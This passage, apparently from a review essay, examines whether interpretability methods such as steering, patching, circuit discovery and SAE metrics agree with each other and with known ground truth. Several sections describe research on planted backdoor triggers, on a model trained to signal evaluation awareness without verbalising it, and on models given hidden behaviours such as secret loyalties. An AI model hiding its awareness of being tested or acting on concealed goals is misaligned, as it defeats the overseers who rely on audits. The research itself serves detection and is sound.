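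They also compared concept vectors with random ones. When they steered Qwen3 8B against five directions linked to successful jailbreaks, the average harmfulness of its responses to attacks fell from 0.53 to 0.08, compared with a fall to 0.38 for random directions. The choice of direction therefore mattered, but a comparison with neighbouring concepts would have tested the labels more strictly.

### Different directions with the same effect

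Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even successful steering can't identify a unique direction. A small example shows why. Suppose that a layer has three neurons with activations a₁, a₂ and a₃, and that the rest of the network uses them as follows:

formality = a₁ + a₂

length = a₃

Three very different steering vectors then have the same effect:

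| Vector added | Change in formality | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0) | +2 | 0 |
| (7, −5, 0) | +2 | 0 |

The third vector is the first plus 5 × (1, −1, 0), and adding (1, −1, 0) changes neither output. In general, let J be the matrix that turns a small change in activations into a change in outputs. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then J(v + n) = Jv, so adding any multiple of n to a steering vector v does not change its effect on the outputs.

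Suppose that formal and informal texts differ only on the first neuron. The second neuron then carries no information about formality, yet steering along it works perfectly.

The algebra is correct, but it is less clear how often real networks have directions with no effect at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length barely changed the resulting text's classifier scores. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

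But the added vectors did change the models' outputs. In Qwen, they shifted the scores for possible next tokens about as much as the original steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one shifted these scores even more. However, replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length makes a change about 1.41 times as long as adding the second vector does, which is enough to explain the difference in Qwen. Their results therefore support the narrower claim that many vectors can have similar effects on the score for one trait while changing other things about the output.

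Successful steering therefore shows only that a direction can control a behaviour, though a failure at reasonable strengths can still count against an interpretation.

Measuring other traits narrows the possibilities. If a third output, politeness, depended only on a₂, measuring it would distinguish (2, 0, 0) from (0, 2, 0). But in a linear model, each new measurement removes at most one dimension. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, measuring the effects on all 1,036 of Scherbakov and colleagues' concept pairs would still leave at least 3,060 dimensions along which a vector could change without affecting any of the measurements.

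In the small example, researchers could find the right neuron by recording activations on ordinary text, where only the first neuron varies with formality. They could confirm the choice by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. Replacing the first neuron's activation would stop the network from distinguishing formal from informal text, while replacing the second's would not affect how it does so.

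## Where a fact or task is handled: disagreement among causal methods

Researchers often use an intervention as the final check on an interpretation, because it measures an effect instead of a correlation. But there are many ways to intervene on a network, and they can locate the same fact or task in different parts of it.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must get the fact from its weights. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for where in the network such facts are stored. Their results pointed to the early to middle MLP layers (blocks of ordinary neurons, separate from the transformer's attention heads). They therefore designed ROME, an editing method that changes a fact by altering the weights of one such layer.

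*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing predicts where editing works, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the model's input for the subject, so that the model no longer recognises it. In the Space Needle example, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in one place and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

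tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (original − noised)

If restoring a layer raised the probability to 0.462, the layer's tracing effect would be 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

The edits used ROME to make the model give a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The editing score was the increase in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

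Tracing effects barely predicted editing success in GPT-J, though the two should rise together if tracing shows where to edit a fact. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, their correlation across facts was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

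These figures partly reflect how often ROME succeeds. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7 per cent must therefore come from the last layer's poor results, which left little for tracing to predict. Tracing explained only about 2 per cent of that remainder. The team also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, which left much more to predict, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

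Successfully editing a fact at layer 6 is very weak evidence that the fact is stored there, because the edit would probably have worked at layer 13 or 21 too. This is true even if tracing also pointed to layer 6, so that the two causal methods agree. To use editing as a check on location, researchers have to show that it works worse at other layers.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing measures where activations carry information about a fact, while editing measures where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit to one layer might override information from many others. Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit at, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens. On this view, "where the fact is stored" refers to two different traits, so the low correlation between the methods doesn't mean that either has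 failed.

### Patching along a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit could work in a layer that does not store the fact. They studied patches that replace the activation along one direction instead of in a whole component. Let v be a direction of length 1, h the activations on the original input, and h′ the activations on another input. The patched activations are:

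h + (v · h′ − v · h) × v

Their example is a network that copies a number, x. Its three neurons have the activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output.

The table shows the effect of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

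| What the patch replaces | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons, in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The single direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

When we patch along the combined direction, the difference between the two inputs comes from the first neuron, but the patch spreads it over both neurons. This switches on the second neuron, which no ordinary input does. The output is then exactly what we would expect if the direction carried the number. If a direction includes a component that later layers ignore, that component doesn't affect the output in steering, but in patching it helps determine how far the activations move.

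Ablation does not expose the problem. Setting the activation along the combined direction to zero changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which lowers the output from 1 to 0. Ablating the third neuron also gives 0. Two standard causal tests would therefore both indicate that the network uses the combined direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone, so the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". According to an earlier study, some attention heads pass the position of the repeated name to later heads, which use it to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but the earlier study found no significant contribution from it.

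The team searched this MLP layer for the direction along which patching would best make the model act as if the first two names were swapped. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The second column of the table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

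| What the patch replaces | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

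The unread part of a direction is the part that cannot affect later calculations. For the residual stream, these are the calculations of the heads that choose the name. Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the model's preference, but most of this effect disappeared without the unread part. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, so the search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

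They then applied the same reasoning to facts. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit was roughly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, which almost completely failed without the unread part. An edit can therefore open a new route to an answer in a layer that never stored the old one, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere. Edits are meant to change the network, so this is not a defect in ROME.

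### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the check for an unread part would also rule out the third neuron in the copying network, which does carry the number.

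The output of that network depends only on the activation along (0, 2, 1). The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which points the same way, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues patched from input 5 into input 1 along only the first of these vectors, the output rose to 1.8 instead of 5.

However, the formula for patching requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it would make the loss even larger, but after rescaling, the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The third neuron therefore passes the check. The combined direction also passes, because removing its unread part leaves a vector along (0, 2, 1) too. With or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. It is more informative in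 GPT-2 Small, where later layers can read 768 of the MLP layer's 3,072 dimensions instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also note that the patch to the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They report success rates of around 85 per cent in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a component that removes half of the model's preference when patched matters even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer. In their experiments on facts, the patches did change the answers.

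Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP layer could contain two directions that both carry the position of the name but whose effects normally cancel out, like (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) in the copying network. Patching one of them would then reveal something real about the network. They think such a pair is unlikely, partly because the same argument would apply to almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate. Wu and colleagues see no reason to dismiss such directions, which they consider simple facts about how networks represent information.

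The patch is good evidence that changing the direction can control the output, but poor evidence that the model normally relies on that direction, because replacing the whole layer's activations does not make the model act as if the names were swapped.

### Different circuits, similar behaviour

A circuit is a claim about many connections at once, so two results can differ in more ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models in the Pythia family. Each prompt has the form A B C D … A B C, and the model should continue with D. For each model, they used words from four frequency bands and a mixture of all four, with three fresh samples for each of these five conditions.

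Their algorithm, ACDC, tests connections one at a time. It replaces the value a connection carries with the one from a prompt without the repetition, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting sets of connections.

| Model size | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
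| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The team started with the connections that all five conditions shared, then added those found in only one. They measured transfer by dividing the average gain in accuracy on the other conditions by the gain on the condition where the added connections were found. In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by only 0.37, but connections that seemed specific to one band helped almost as much with the others. Someone who compared only the lists of connections might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

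Makou and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe the circuits as producing equivalent outputs. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were 92 per cent accurate on more common words, but circuits from the two higher-frequency bands were only 72 per cent accurate on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words were also larger, which may explain the difference.

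They also report almost no correlation between overlap and transfer within each model. Transfer was high in most cases, which limits how strong the correlation could be, so the high transfer is more convincing evidence than the weak correlation.

High transfer would mean little if the procedure could not detect different mechanisms, so the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules. In these models, the average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect a real difference in mechanism, at least in small models built to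 have one.

A higher overlap doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. The team also used EAP-IG, a method that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients instead of removing connections one at a time. In the 160-million-parameter model, EAP-IG circuits of the same size had an overlap of 0.42 with ACDC's. This is more than the overlap between ACDC's own circuits in the largest model. But the EAP-IG circuits were 15 per cent accurate, compared with 92 per cent for ACDC's.

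Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined why EAP-IG's circuits vary. They compared the circuits it found on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set. A new method, CEAP, weights the gradients differently, and its circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's. Some of the variation therefore comes from the method and not the network.

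Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for individual prompts about subject-verb agreement formed two groups, depending on the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of templates is unlimited.

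Makou and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because circuits with little overlap can be largely interchangeable. But Makou and colleagues changed only the words of the prompt, not its structure, so the templates may still involve different mechanisms. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would test whether the circuits are interchangeable.

### Two algorithms in one small network

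Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked every possible circuit in a small network, which nobody can do in a large model. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they had trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. They ran each circuit as if it were the whole network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. The neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, all consistent with their activations.

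They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that the inputs are not both 1 (NAND). The other checks separately whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1.

| A | B | OR | NAND | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
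| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intermediate steps are different. If the network computes OR, for example, there should be neurons whose state is the same for the last three rows. The team looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each step, and tested them by patching in activations from other inputs. A match was perfect if the network's output always changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even a perfect score on this causal test did not show which algorithm the network used.

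The number of circuits overstates the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. The test for circuits was also lenient, because a circuit only had to be sufficient for the task. Requiring that the full network fail without the circuit would probably rule out some of the 85. The two algorithms are a more serious problem, because they had passed a test based on interventions.

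It is unclear how far this result extends to larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so their size would tend to increase the number of interpretations and their range of tasks would tend to reduce it. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

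Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. They think choosing the simplest one would not settle the matter, because it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation only because it uses one more neuron.

### What should count as agreement?

Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* requires at least two methods from different families of evidence to agree on a circuit before it is accepted. One method could be based on the network's weights and the other on interventions, but two kinds of ablation would not be enough. For circuits of up to 20 components, the criterion suggests a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.5 as a reasonable threshold, so two circuits of 20 components would have to share at least 14.

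The project's own circuits for subject-verb agreement failed this test. A circuit based on weights had almost no overlap with one based on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. The project offers three possible explanations: one method is faulty, the methods respond to different real properties, or "the circuit for subject-verb agreement" is not a single well-defined thing. These resemble Campbell and Fiske's explanations for a low correlation between two tests. The criterion requires researchers to report such a disagreement instead of choosing the result they prefer.

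A fixed threshold is hard to justify, though, because the overlap expected by chance depends on circuit size. Two random circuits that each contain a share p of a network's connections have an expected overlap of about p / (2 − p). Makou and colleagues' circuits contained about 31 per cent of the connections in the smallest model and 3 per cent in the largest, so chance would give overlaps of about 0.18 and 0.01. The overlap of 0.37 in the largest model is far above the level expected by chance.

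A method's agreement with itself matters too. In the three largest models, ACDC's circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by less than 0.5. These circuits have far more than 20 parts, so the proposed threshold does not apply to them directly, but we can't expect a second method to match ACDC better than ACDC matches itself. Campbell and Fiske put reliabilities in their matrix for the same reason. Under the criterion, stability under resampling counts as a separate family of evidence that can be paired with another method. But in Campbell and Fiske's terms it measures reliability, so it can't replace a second method.

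As with the neurons for nouns and verbs in BERT, researchers need to know how much the circuit one method finds for grammatical agreement overlaps with the circuit another method finds for a different task, such as copying.

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes a rule based on what circuits do instead of which components they contain. One application is how a model expresses gender when it translates into French. The circuit has to meet three requirements:

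- Necessity. Ablating it makes the model worse at the task.
- Sufficiency. Patching it with activations from a sentence that requires a different gender changes the translation accordingly.
- Invariance. These effects hold across source languages and styles, and patching from a sentence with the same meaning in another language changes little.

The rule also includes a discriminant test, in which researchers patch components that track a nuisance, such as which language the sentence is in, and check that the translation's gender hardly changes. They make the pass mark strict enough that few random circuits, and few circuits chosen to predict the nuisance, pass the same tests. Low overlap between languages is not a reason for rejection, because the components may differ from one language to another.

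Long proposes experiments but reports no results. He acknowledges that several circuits could pass. This matters more for claims about where the model performs a task than for claims about how, because someone who wants to monitor or edit particular components needs to know which ones the model uses.

All of Long's tests are interventions, so the same error can affect them all. In the copying network, the combined direction would pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency, because ablating it always reduces the output to zero and patching it always produces the new number. Recording the neurons' activations without intervening would reveal the mistake, since the second neuron, through which both interventions work, is never active then.

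## Systems whose workings are known: does agreement track the truth?

We can call the combined direction in the copying network a mistake only because we know what every neuron in that network does. Nobody has a comparable description of a language model. To find out how often interpretations are right, researchers have to study machines that people designed, or networks in which they have planted a known mechanism.

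### A chip with 3,510 transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They could record every transistor at every moment, and engineers already know what each part of the chip does. They used three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) in place of an animal's behaviours.

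The lesion test forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two, 186 stopped one, and 1,565 made no difference. These counts total 3,511, one more than the number of transistors tested. Transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if its start-up needs the damaged one. Someone who knew nothing about processors might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors".

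A discriminant test doesn't catch this mistake, because each of the 186 transistors matters for one game and not for the other two. The test compared each game label only with other games, but the right label was an operation. Testing more games might have exposed some of the wrong labels without suggesting better ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as confusing causal relevance with causal role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region stops the singing, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The paper attributes the sudden loss to disruption of other circuits downstream.

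Jonas and Kording also counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before each pixel of Space Invaders appeared, and plotted this against the pixel's brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" doesn't compare the lesion and tuning results for the same transistor, so it shows two methods failing separately rather than agreeing on an error. But agreement would have been easy to find. At least 44 per cent of the transistors are necessary for Space Invaders, so even if tuning were unrelated to necessity, we would expect about two of the five tuned transistors to be necessary. A researcher could then have reported that observation and intervention had both singled them out.

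Other methods did better. Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another, and correctly found that the registers (small internal stores) affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But when the chip ran the game Pitfall, they missed the influence in the opposite direction. When they reduced all the activity to six components, some closely followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. Both findings are true, but they explain little about how the chip computes.

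The processor does many things at once while a game starts, so more recordings of the same three games would not have helped. Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation instead. They also point out that someone who knew processors contain adders could have looked for one.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier by altering some of its training data. Four faults were triggered by small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label an image "bullfrog". Four were triggered by visual styles, and four by ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it label an image "cicada".

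The team first tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to an answer. They gave each tool images containing a patch and correlated the highlighted pixels with the patch's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the effect, consistently beat a simple edge detector. Ten of the tools rely on gradients, so they could easily make the same errors. But the team didn't compare the tools with each other, so we can't tell from the results how often they did.

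They then tested nine ways of synthesizing images that might reveal a trigger, without using any examples of it. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. On average, people chose correctly no more than half the time with any method (guessing would give 12.5 per cent), and no method worked for style triggers. Another 100 people saw images from all nine methods and did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

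This result supports pooling evidence from different methods rather than requiring them to agree. The methods succeeded on different triggers in ways that were hard to predict, so a rule that accepted only answers supported by several methods would have rejected some correct ones.

### Planted circuits

The program Tracr turns short algorithms into the weights of transformers, so each transformer's circuit is known. But most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero, which makes them very unlike trained ones. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow the same algorithms.

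Suppose an algorithm counts the letters in a word and then compares that count with another. During training, the team replaced the value of the component assigned to the count with its value from a different input, and penalised the network unless its output changed as the algorithm's would. They also replaced the values of components outside the planned circuit and penalised any change in the output. Without that second penalty, components outside the circuit performed part of the computation.

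The team used 16 of the collection's 86 networks to compare five methods. They scored each method by AUROC, here the probability that a connection in the planted circuit ranks above one outside it. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits people had found by hand showed no clear difference between the two, so knowing the true circuits helped distinguish the methods. ACDC and the gradient-based EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, but 16 networks are too few to establish the team's conclusion that they are equally good.

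In the newest study, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a network on planted circuits to recognise the circuits in other models. Its median AUROC was 0.946 on 16 held-out cases. A second method, fitted to each case separately, reached 0.950, and both were competitive with older methods. The risk of training on planted circuits is that the network could learn how circuits look when researchers plant them. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models with planted circuits and say they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

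Even for a planted circuit, correctness depends on the kind of intervention used to test it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with values from other inputs or with averages, components outside the circuits had almost no effect. When they set activations to zero instead (zero ablation), the median component outside the circuit in one network changed 75 per cent of the outputs. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

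### Planted features and measures that fail together

Chanin tested measures of SAE quality on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The 35 trained SAEs had room for about a quarter of these features. Chanin compared each measure's scores with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true feature directions. The table shows the rank correlations for measures that used few or many of an SAE's features.

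| Measure | Few features | Many features |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.65 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a handful of SAE features, tracked the truth reasonably well. Targeted probe perturbation resembles a discriminant test. It ablates the SAE features linked to one concept and compares the damage to that concept's probe with the damage to probes for related concepts. But with few features, its scores were unrelated to the truth, and in both settings it tracked SAE quality better for concepts the SAEs had no room to learn. Spurious correlation removal, which measures how far ablation removes a bias from a probe, ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones even in its standard setting.

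These two measures also failed together on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. When they ablated many features, both scores fell during training, so both favoured less trained SAEs over more trained ones. Both measure how ablating SAE features affects probes, and both derive from the same earlier method. Their agreement would have wrongly reassured someone who treated them as independent.

Chanin's measures broadly agreed when ranking very different SAEs of Gemma (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly agreed when ranking similar ones (0.08), although small differences are what researchers usually want to detect.

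### One hidden property, three kinds of method

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, planted a signal in a language model, Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised that someone was testing it, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations with three kinds of method:

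- ten linear probes
- 22 versions of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into scores for words
- Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations

The team built all of them on the original model without using the sign. The table shows AUROC just before the model began its reasoning, for the best version of each method and for TH-16, the direction that worked best for steering. BBH is a set of reasoning problems, WildChat contains real conversations, and the other two sets test awareness of evaluation.

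| Prompts | Best probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle | TH-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

The BBH scores are weak evidence, because whether a prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the three methods' medians fall to 0.53, 0.66 and 0.56. The team also picked the best versions after seeing these results, which favours methods with many versions. The Jacobian Lens's lead is therefore tentative.

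TH-16 detected the sign no better than chance outside BBH. But steering along it raised the share of answers with the sign from 5 to 41 per cent on one set of harmful requests. This is another case where the better direction for detecting something differs from the better direction for changing it.

Donnelly and colleagues score each method separately. They don't report whether predictions were right more often on prompts where the probe, the lens and the oracle agreed, a comparison that would directly test whether agreement tracks the truth. The main results of the trigger, circuit and SAE studies also don't show whether it does.

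The sign is also an imperfect standard. It was more common on prompts where the original model had mentioned that a question looked like a test (a correlation of 0.42), but slightly less common where the model had suspected an evaluator's intentions (−0.09). A probe for suspicions about intentions could therefore be accurate and still score badly against the sign. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a low correlation between two tests of one construct can't show which test is inaccurate.

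### How realistic are planted answers?

Gupta and colleagues' networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. They also resemble ordinary networks more closely than compiled networks do in how ACDC behaves on them. But each network performs only one small task. Training also penalised any contribution from outside the circuit, which discourages the backup components that make ablation hard to interpret in language models.

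Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a "worst-case analysis", meaning that methods that fail on it won't work on the most advanced language models. This may be unfair to some gradient-based methods, which could have done badly because the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly as a result of how the team trained them. Makou and colleagues note concerns that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to ordinary transformers, and their own experiment gives this some support. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC on the planted circuits, but its circuits were far less accurate in one of their Pythia models.

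How researchers plant an answer also affects how easily it is found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalties. An automated investigator found the behaviours more easily in models trained on documents than in models trained on demonstrations. This is a form of method variance, so a good benchmark should plant each answer in several ways. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that planted triggers may be easier to find than real faults because training associates them so strongly with the wrong answer. This concern applies less to their everyday-object triggers, which worked only 31 to 43 per cent of the time, than to their patches and styles, which worked at least 82 per cent of the time.

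Artificial data can reproduce some known problems with SAEs. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same gap between reconstructing activations and learning good features that researchers see in language models. In a smaller artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, three kinds of SAE explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted features.

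### Validation is not identification

In causal inference, evidence identifies an effect if only one answer is compatible with it and the stated assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often report that an interpretation passed a test without stating the assumptions under which passing would identify a mechanism. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not switch on a dormant route to the output. In the copying network, the combined direction passes the patching test only because that assumption is false. Lin and Liu want researchers who make causal claims to list their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

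Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed assumptions in part. Five treated success on a test as support for a causal claim without separating the two, three did so partly, and two kept them apart. Lin and Liu chose the papers to illustrate their argument, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. Some judgements are also debatable. For example, Lin and Liu write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched directions alone produced the effect, although the Makelov paper challenged this kind of inference.

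In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. They again found no dedicated section, but they saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal one. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a test result for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the coders was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether the papers disclosed assumptions. The audits make it plausible that many authors leave assumptions unstated, but the case for stating them doesn't depend on the counts.

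The objection is strongest against claims to have found the mechanism behind a behaviour, especially since several circuits can fit the same evidence. Meeting Campbell and Fiske's standard supports a weaker claim. For example, a matrix can show that "snout" describes a set of neurons better than "dog" does. A researcher who claims only this does not need to rule out other descriptions that fit equally well, but still has to assume that errors shared by the methods did not produce the difference.

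Stating assumptions can help researchers find the rival interpretations they need to test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well, and further tests on the same data would support both. A researcher who wrote down the assumption that the neuron does not simply respond to men would know to test it on female doctors and on men with other jobs.
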